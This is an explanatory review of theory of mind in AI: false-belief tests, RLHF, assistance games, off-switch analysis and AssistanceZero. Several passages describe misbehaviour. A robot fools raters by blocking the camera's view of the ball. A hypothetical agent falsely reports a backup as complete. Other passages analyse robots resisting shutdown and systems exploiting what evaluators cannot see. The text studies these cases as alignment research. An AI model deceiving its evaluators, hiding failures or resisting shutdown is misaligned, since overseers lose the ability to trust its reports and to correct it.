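# Theory of mind in AI systems: whether modelling the evaluator's mental states is needed for safe and useful behaviour

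## Theory of mind, evaluators, and what "needed" can mean

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain what they do. Adults do this constantly, mostly without noticing. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of someone who sees a woman searching through her purse and thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there. Although the woman has said nothing, the onlooker has explained her searching by attributing a desire and a belief to her.

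Theory of mind matters to AI because companies train and test assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on the judgements of evaluators, who may be people or other programs. The evaluators stand in for the users whom the assistant will help. Researchers disagree about whether an assistant needs a model of what evaluators and users believe and want. Some hold that nothing can reliably help a person without such a model. Others regard it as unnecessary, or as a hazard, because a system that accurately represents its evaluator's beliefs also represents what the evaluator will fail to notice.

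### The term and its test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in their work with chimpanzees. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them can help predict behaviour. Neither reason requires the theory to be accurate, or the individual to be able to state it.

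Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. They paused each tape near the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. They interpreted her choices to mean that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that she recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it.

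The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators proposed a stricter test. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains its logic. If someone looks for chocolate where it really is, an observer can predict this from its location alone. The observer has to consider what the person believes only when that person is wrong about where the chocolate is.

Wimmer and Perner turned the idea into an experiment with children in 1983, using a story that Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) retell in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is still there. Wimmer and Perner's abstract, which PsychTable's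 *Theory of Mind* reprints, gives the results for children who heard two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The youngest children tend to choose the drawer rather than guess at random. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found the same improvement with age, from below chance to above it, across countries and versions of the task.

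Passing and failing are both harder to interpret than they seem. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which a photograph, rather than a person's belief, is out of date, so they may have trouble with outdated representations in general. Bloom and German also point to an experiment in which two-year-olds asked a parent for a toy on a high shelf. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. Children too young to pass the Maxi test can therefore still adjust to what a parent has seen.

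*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the order of a question as the number of mental-state attributions needed to answer it. The Maxi question is first-order because it only requires working out what Maxi thinks. "Where does his mother think Maxi will look?" is second-order because the answer contains a belief about a belief. Premack and Woodruff put the limit of what people can comfortably follow at about four steps. The same distinction applies to AI. What an evaluator believes an assistant did is a first-order question, while what the evaluator believes the assistant was trying to do is second-order, if one grants that the assistant tries to do things.

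### Reading behaviour and reading minds

The duller explanation of Sarah's success has a modern version, which philosophers call smart behaviour-reading. Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, illustrates it with Jill, who is in running clothes, red in the face and out of breath, and is filling a glass at the tap. A mind-reader infers that Jill is thirsty and wants a drink, and so predicts that she will drink. A behaviour-reader makes the same prediction directly from the clothes, the breathing and the glass, because drinking has usually followed such scenes.

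Mental-state attribution and behaviour-reading are hard to tell apart from the outside. A low-ranking chimpanzee will go for hidden food if a dominant rival did not see where the food was put. The chimpanzee could be reasoning about what the rival knows, or it could be using a rule about whether there was a clear line from the rival's open eyes to the food. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues argue more generally that, because all the evidence for a mental state is behaviour and surroundings, a sceptic can always restate the explanation in those terms. Borg accepts that people do a good deal of behaviour-reading but argues that it succeeds only against a background of mental-state attribution.

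The methods do make different predictions in situations with no close precedent. Suppose a woman who has bought oat milk every week for a year comes home with cow's milk because the cartons look alike. A program that predicts from purchases alone will shift its forecast a little towards cow's milk. A program that represents her as wanting oat milk and believing she had picked it up will predict that she returns the carton. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) bases the case for machine theory of mind on this kind of advantage. He argues that prediction from patterns cannot explain why people act as they do, and that theory of mind might cope better with rare events. He also acknowledges that if a machine has to learn its theories of people from the same observations, it is an open question how those theories can cover cases the observations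 leave out.

### Where evaluators enter training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and evaluators have a different part in each.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a neural network predicts the next word or word-fragment in a vast body of text, and a training program improves the predictions by adjusting the billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. Nobody grades these predictions, because the right answer is already in the text. Evaluators act only beforehand, when developers or their filtering programs decide which pages are worth training on. But people wrote most of that text, and a lot of it is about what people want and mistakenly believe, so a network that predicts it well may also learn some model of minds. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because it was trained on so much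 human text.

The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and the network learns to imitate the answers. The evaluator here is whoever decides whether an answer is good enough to copy, such as the contractor who writes it or the editor who rejects it. A model can also do this job. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes a procedure in which the model learned to criticise and revise its own responses against a written list of principles, and in a second phase AI-generated feedback replaced human feedback.

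Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works through comparisons:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the choices, commonly with the formula P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean even odds; if A is ahead by 2, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 88%.
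3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

In the last step, a reward model replaces the human raters and trains the assistant on predictions of which answers they would have picked. A reward model is therefore a human model in the broad sense, a representation that predicts what people do, approve of or want. But the formula doesn't separate what the raters wanted from what they believed, and in Borg's terms the reward model is closer to a behaviour-reader. If raters chose an answer because they misunderstood it, the reward model learns to give similar answers high scores.

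Automatic graders do not need the comparisons. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the submitted code. For open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer, developers use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model applies one at a time. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge receives a question, a candidate response and one criterion, and predicts whether the response meets it. The paper used the output of another model, GPT-4o, as the standard for whether these predictions were correct. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies them.

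An experiment in *Rubricon* (2026) shows how small the human evaluator's role can be. The researchers trained a small open model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and held back 500 for testing. Programs generated the training rubrics, and human experts wrote the test rubrics. A single model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applied both, so any quirk in how it reads a rubric could raise both the training and test scores. Graders may also need some theory of mind. Chen and colleagues point out that when an automatic grader built on GPT-4 marks answers to questions about characters' beliefs, its accuracy may depend on how well it can follow beliefs itself.

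### Four parties who want different things

A grader is an evaluator that assigns the score. Graders, raters, developers and users are easily confused with one another when all are called "the human" whom an assistant serves. Suppose a man asks whether he can take a common painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets. During training, a rater had compared two answers to a similar question. One was a firm "yes". The other explained that it depends on the tablet and on how well his kidneys work, and asked which tablet he was taking. The rater had no training in pharmacy and two minutes per pair, and picked the firm answer because it sounded more knowledgeable.

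The rater wanted an answer that sounded expert. The reward model, the grader here, was trained on thousands of such picks and gives higher scores to confident wording, though it doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense. The developer asked for accuracy in its guidelines and would also like customers to come back. The man needs the correct answer, however many conditions it comes with, but an assistant with a perfect model of the rater would tell him "yes".

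### Four choices inside the question

Whether theory of mind is "needed" depends on whose mind is being modelled. A system can use a model of the evaluator to predict what will be approved, but predicting what will help the user draws on a model of the user. The painkiller case shows that these two predictions can be very different.

The answer also depends on whether the training procedure or the assistant does the modelling. A training procedure can contain a model of the rater, such as a correction for what raters are unlikely to know, and produce an assistant that has no such model. An assistant can also acquire a model of the rater that nobody designed, because having one raises its score.

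A model of someone's mind can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit model has separate parts for beliefs and goals, so an engineer can identify the variable that represents what the user thinks. An implicit model is whatever a trained network has learned that serves the same function. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over whether machines "have" theory of mind to a similar ambiguity, between giving the answers people give and computing them the way people do. Their example is a robot programmed only to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, which passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself. An implicit model also need not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that a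 language model handled false beliefs with much the same internal components that it used for outdated photographs and for copied variables in computer code. Anyone who says that assistants need theory of mind has to say whether an implicit model is enough. If it is, the claim becomes much harder to refute, because a defender can attribute an implicit model to any successful assistant.

The last choice is whether theory of mind is supposed to be needed for usefulness or for safety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that research on human-computer interaction has long assumed that computers with some theory of mind will be better at predicting how people react and at adapting to them. Cuzzolin extends the claim to safety. Both claims are that theory of mind helps, which is weaker than the claim that it is needed. An experiment in which a user model improves an assistant supports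 only the weaker claim, and a single assistant that did the whole job without a user model would disprove the stronger one.

A coding assistant can be trained with a grader that runs hidden tests on every program it writes. This training needs no model of anyone's mind, including the evaluator's, because the tests either pass or fail. If a user later asks the assistant to "get rid of the error message", deleting the line that prints the message would satisfy the literal request, but the user almost certainly wants the fault repaired. To act on that, the assistant appears to need some representation of what the user wants. Povinelli's challenge applies even here, because a learned rule that such requests call for repairs might work just as well.

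The second case concerns safety. An AI agent backs up a company's files, one folder fails to copy, and the agent reports that the job is complete. The rater reads only the report and approves. Like Maxi, the rater has a false belief that was reasonable given what he saw. Training that takes his approval at face value rewards the false report, which is a reason to include a model of the rater's beliefs in the training procedure so that it can discount such approvals. The case gives no reason to put a model of the rater in the agent, which can copy folders and list failures without one. If the agent did represent which failures the rater cannot see, it would have the information it needed to leave exactly those out of its report.

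## The argument that assistance requires a model of the person's mind

Researchers in robotics and AI alignment have turned the intuition that a coding assistant must grasp what its user wants into a general argument about assistance, and parts of it into mathematics. It has five premises:

1. Assistance succeeds when the person gets what they want.
2. The assistant cannot observe what the person wants.
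3. Its only evidence is what the person says and does.
4. That evidence points to a want only given assumptions about what the person believes and how they choose.
5. Such assumptions are a model of a mind.

If all five premises hold, reliably assisting a person requires a model of that person's mind, either in the assistant or only in the process that trained it.

### Wants, and the evidence for them

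Assistance serves the person's goals, not the machine's. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a coffee example. A robot could watch someone every morning and learn that they want coffee, but it should not learn to want coffee for itself. Its fixed aim should be to do well by the person, and it should learn what that involves.

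Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that doing well by someone means satisfying their preferences. They argue that preferences change over time and with context, and that people construct them from reasons and values that matter more. They think an assistant should meet the standards of its role, and that the people with a stake in it should negotiate those standards. Giving people what they want is sometimes the wrong standard. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, points out that a user may want to harm somebody. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and asks whether an AI should help them smoke.

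The first premise is therefore too simple, but correcting it does little to reduce the need for a model of the person. An assistant can't allow for the smoker's mistake unless it, or whoever trained it, can represent that mistake. A general assistant's role, unlike a spell-checker's, also normally includes finding out what the client wants.

The second premise also seems too strong, because people can often say what they want. Street's example is the request "Help me file my tax return", which could come from someone who wants an adviser, wants to complete the form or wants to learn how filing works. An assistant could find out which by asking one more question. But people also misstate their goals, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and they have wants they have never had occasion to mention. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of his preference not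 to have a scorpion in his bedroom, which he has never had the chance to show by running away from one. How much of what a person wants stays hidden depends on the task, and nothing stays hidden if the whole task is to write a program that passes a known set of tests.

The scorpion example also counts against the premise that a person's words and actions are the only evidence of what they want. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way about scorpions, because nearly everyone values their health. An assistant can use such background knowledge too, and some kinds of help require little else. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes a form of assistance that does not try to infer the person's goal. But where people differ, general expectations are not enough, and the assistant has to learn from the individual.

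### From an action to a want

Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. De Font-Reaulx uses this case to show that one action can fit several combinations of belief and desire. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form. Planning goes from a goal to actions. Inverse planning goes backwards, from the actions to the goal, by Bayes' rule:

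P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The term on the left is the probability of a goal after the observer sees the actions. The last term, the prior, is its probability beforehand. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act in this way, which depends on assumptions about the person. Baker and colleagues assumed that people usually, but not always, take the most efficient route to their goal. The parameter β controls how often they do. When β is very high, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is zero, they act at random.

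A kitchen shows how much depends on the likelihood. Tea is in the left cupboard and coffee in the right, and someone who is equally likely to want either goes to the left. Assume that they know the contents with probability 0.8 and otherwise have the two cupboards the wrong way round. A person who wants tea then goes left with probability 0.8, and a person who wants coffee with probability 0.2, so

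P(wants tea | goes left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now assume that a flatmate swapped the contents yesterday without the person noticing, so the person is wrong about the cupboards with probability 0.9. Someone who wants tea now goes left with probability 0.1 and someone who wants coffee with probability 0.9, so the probability that this person wants tea is 0.1. The tea's location and the person's movement are the same as before, but the new assumption about their beliefs makes that movement stronger evidence for coffee than it previously was for tea.

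The inference also depends on how people choose. If the person in the original kitchen absent-mindedly opens the wrong cupboard one time in ten, the probability of tea drops from 0.8 to 0.74. If they pick a cupboard by tossing a coin, the probability is 0.5 and the observer has learned nothing. The fourth premise is therefore the firmest of the five, because Bayes' rule needs a likelihood, and a likelihood is an assumption about how wants lead to actions.

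Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They showed sixteen participants animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. Participants took account of routes the alien had passed up. If it walked around a wall with a gap in it, they lowered their estimate for the goal it could have reached faster through the gap. Across 99 animations, a version of inverse planning that allowed for occasional changes of goal had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal. But a crude rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it has just moved towards, had a correlation of 0.96, because it gave the same answers as the changing-goal version in most of the mazes. The rule failed mainly where the alien's latest steps were ambiguous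 but its earlier ones were not.

### Whether such assumptions are a model of a mind

The crude rule's success raises Povinelli's challenge about behaviour-reading again. A likelihood could be just a table of how often people with a given goal do a given thing, one that leaves out what they think. The maze model has no separate variable for beliefs. It assumes that the alien can see the entire maze, so the alien's beliefs always match the maze. That model could represent the first kitchen only by treating false beliefs as noise, and it would reach the opposite of the correct conclusion about the second.

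*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) examines how people infer others' beliefs as well as their desires. In its main example, a hungry student sees a Korean food truck, walks past it and around a building to check the far parking space, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. Observers judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far space, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

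Sixteen participants rated the student's beliefs and desires in 73 scenes of this type. The full model's estimates of his desires correlated with their ratings at 0.91. When the researchers removed the possibility of false belief from the model, that correlation fell to 0.72, and the correlation for beliefs fell from 0.78 to about zero. So even an observer who only cares what the student wants has a reason to track what he believes.

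The researchers also fitted a set of cues based purely on movement. These predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did, at 0.77, but were much worse on desires, at 0.62. In a second experiment, participants had to infer the locations of three food carts from someone's path, and the cues reached 0.61 against the full model's 0.91. These results favour mental-state attribution over simple cues. However, all of these numbers measure agreement with human observers, so they are evidence about how people infer wants, and an assistant might do it differently. A trained network could produce good likelihoods with only an implicit model. The fifth premise is true almost by definition if that counts as a model of a mind, but false as it stands if the model must be explicit, because the maze model infers goals without representing beliefs.

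### Assistance games

Ben and the hungry student don't know that anyone is drawing conclusions from what they do. Someone with an assistant does know, and can act so as to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues captured this in a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which later work usually calls an assistance game. It consists of:

- S, the possible states of the world;
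- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants;
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀(s, θ), the probabilities with which the game draws the first state and θ;
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

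The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know P₀. In each round both see the state, act and collect the same reward. Together they try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ each round. Since the robot's reward depends on θ, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, although the rules don't require either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible value.

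In their example of teaching, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, a very slight preference for paperclips. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes people ignore it would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. Efficient behaviour is therefore not always the best demonstration, and a robot that assumes every human action is efficient has the wrong model of a person who is trying to teach it.

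*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the human in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an outside source of feedback, whereas in an assistance game the human is a second agent acting in the same environment. RLHF raters also judge one response at a time, so the assistant has little incentive to ask a question now in order to do better later.

Preference training records which answer a rater chose and makes only a simple assumption about why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of c). The formula that turns reward-model scores into predicted choices is the same model with two options and β set to 1. The training procedure therefore assumes that raters know what is good and sometimes make random mistakes. It does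 not account for false beliefs, such as a rater's impression that the confident answer about painkillers was the accurate one.

In an assistance game, a rater's choice is evidence about θ, but what it shows can depend on what the rater believed, as in the cupboard example. The basic definition lets both players see the whole state, so a designer who wants the robot to allow for a rater's ignorance has to build that ignorance into the game.

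### Letting a person press the off switch

The same uncertainty about θ provides an argument about safety. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off switch alone. In their game, the robot can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch.

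Suppose the robot calculates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A human who makes the wrong decision with probability e allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

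0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game in a similar way, with a single probability that the human acts rationally.

The figure 0.4 is also the probability that the robot does harm by acting alone. The two match because, when the stakes are equal in both directions, waiting helps exactly when the human makes mistakes less often than the robot would. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would gain by waiting only if the human erred less than 5% of the time.

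Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more general versions. With a perfectly rational human, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If it is certain of the action's value, it has no reason to wait for a human who might err. If it treats a press of the switch as a random event, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. So the robot has a reason to keep the switch only if its model connects the human's decisions with what is good for the human. In the paper's own counterexample, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the toddler switch it off.

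Deference therefore depends on estimates of how wrong the robot might be and how reliable the person is. Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then cannot identify useful actions to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone when the human is boundedly rational, but uncertainty may not be sufficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

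Later results make the argument look even more conditional. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads a robot to resist shutdown even when it shares the human's aims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot can serve them better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions. This is awkward for safety, because the better a robot's model of the person becomes, the less it gains from obeying them. *The Oversight Game* also cites a framework by Nayebi that provably secures deference without any uncertainty about preferences.

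### When the model of the person is wrong

A model of the person can also be wrong. Street imagines a language model that concludes from a user's complaints about their boss that they want to resign, and sends a resignation email, when the user only wanted clarification about a new project.

Less obvious mistakes can leave a person with no way to correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. A human and a robot take turns adding blocks to complete one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape, an L, needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. For the other shape, the side is the only useful place to build next.

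The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. When the human places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the other shape rises from b to 2b / (1 + b), because someone building an L would have made that move only half the time. For example, a probability of 0.3 rises to 0.46. The robot still considers the L more likely, so it completes the L by putting a block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot completes the L with a block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, the human has no move that prevents an L.

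A robot that assumes the human is trying to communicate does better. It reasons that someone who wanted an L would have chosen the top, where the meaning would be clear, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Other researchers object that such a robot is more sensitive to errors in its model of the person, because people don't always choose their actions in order to inform. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more to what people do whether or not its model is accurate, which gives people more control over the outcome. Their proofs cover only games in which a single move can settle what the goal is, so their reply has not been tested in harder cases.

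Several papers measure the harm done by wrong assumptions about a person. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than irrationality itself. In one simulation, a person who looks only four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward. A robot that assumes they compared all the rewards concludes that they care little for a distant one they never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about what feedback a person could have given. In the most extreme case, the robot takes someone's feedback to be the worst possible for their true goal and moves strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

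How seriously this problem weakens the whole approach depends on whether small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions they consider reasonable, under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Under those conditions, work on better models of people is worthwhile. For anyone who trains on human feedback, the alternative to a carefully chosen model is usually a careless one, since RLHF also makes assumptions about raters. The objection therefore supports methods that don't infer wants at all more than it supports RLHF.

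### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house together in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players score +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

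The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is model-free: it adjusts behaviour according to the rewards that follow, without learning to predict what will happen next. The assistants could build houses easily when they had the plan, but without it they learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan would sometimes lose a point. The clearest signal early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to be a mistake, so the assistants stopped doing either.

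Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting what the human wants from choosing how to help. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, which also determine who has won, but an assistant isn't told what the human will do next or which blocks are correct. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave their network four outputs. Two of them, as in AlphaZero, suggest actions and estimate how well things are going. The other two predict the human's next action and the type of block that belongs at each position in the plan. The search uses these predictions to simulate the results of each possible action.

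The researchers tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training. A program that imitates human players took the human's part.

| Assistant | Share of plan completed | Human's building actions | Assistant's share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, with rewards only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
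| The same, with an extra signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human 42 actions and completed more of the house. Rewarding an assistant only for its own actions helped PPO slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant may benefit from preventing the human from acting.

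In the bottom row, the assistant runs without search, so it no longer uses its predictions of the human's actions or of the plan. It takes the action the network suggests and does equally well. Explicitly predicting what the human wants and will do was therefore useful in training but unnecessary afterwards. The assistant may still represent the plan implicitly, since all four outputs share most of the network.

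Training also required a simulated human. The researchers compared eight, most of them trained on only 18 recorded games by five people. Programs that only pursued the reward imitated people poorly. One finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, while real players finished 80%. The best pure imitator predicted individual actions well but finished only 41%, apparently because small errors built up. A mixture of imitation and planning reached 75%, and assistants trained with such mixtures generally did best with the other simulated humans too.

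Real people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained by imitation, roughly as language models are before RLHF. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would remove several other blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

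The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because the imitating assistant had only nine games by the expert to learn from in its final stage. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test full RLHF, which is hard to apply when half of an assistant's actions are steps to the left or right. But PPO and AssistanceZero worked with the same simulated human on the same houses, and AssistanceZero, which predicted the human's plan, did far better. This is good evidence that inferring what someone wants makes an assistant better. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because the human in this game sees both the plan and the house and has few opportunities to be wrong about either. An assistant can therefore do well in the game by modelling the human's desires, with almost no model of their beliefs.

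### Training and deployment

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah likes assistance games as a way to think about how a system should behave once people are using it. He is less sure what they imply for training, where he expects people to be absent or to contribute only a small part of the data. The game fits deployment more naturally than training because a user has a goal that the assistant doesn't know, and the two can talk.

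To train an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that developers collect task descriptions, have one language model play a user who wants a given task done, and have another judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant did it. They argue that the assistant would have less reason to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool a judge that has the task description. But the judge is also a grader and may have its own blind spots. The proposal is more convincing for code, where hidden tests could replace the judge and would reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the user never notices.

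*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework at deployment, using a method called REVOIR that requires no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant could act with that answer. REVOIR asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering it.

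On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. The users in these tests were themselves language models, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made sure that the simulated user inside REVOIR differed from the one it was helping. REVOIR states its guesses about what the user wants in readable sentences, but any assumptions about what the user believes remain implicit in the language model that plays the user.

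## Interpreting feedback by what the evaluator believed

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested an early form of RLHF on simulated robots. Raters compared short video clips, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach one robot a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that another robot, which was supposed to grasp a ball, learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from the raters' viewpoint.

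The raters wanted a grasp and thought they saw one, so their approval was good evidence that they valued grasping. But the training procedure credited the approval to what the robot had actually done, which was to hover its hand in front of the ball. The robot then did more of this, though the raters had given no evidence that they valued it. A procedure that took account of the camera angle could have credited the approval to the behaviour the raters believed they were watching. The rating would still have been useful, just as you can learn what someone wants when they open the wrong cupboard, if you know what they think is inside.

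OpenAI's researchers used a simpler solution, adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. If developers can improve the raters' view this easily, they don't need to model the raters' mistakes. Modelling those mistakes makes more sense when nobody has time to look at everything, for example when an agent's work fills thousands of lines of logs.

### What RLHF rewards when raters see only part

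Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what a system does. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, while the full sequence of events s stays hidden. From o the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might have occurred. If G(s) is how much a sequence is really worth to the rater, then

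apparent worth of o = the sum, over all s, of B(s | o) × G(s).

The rater compares observations by how good they look, with the same random mistakes that RLHF normally assumes. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns how good the observations look and trains the system to look good.

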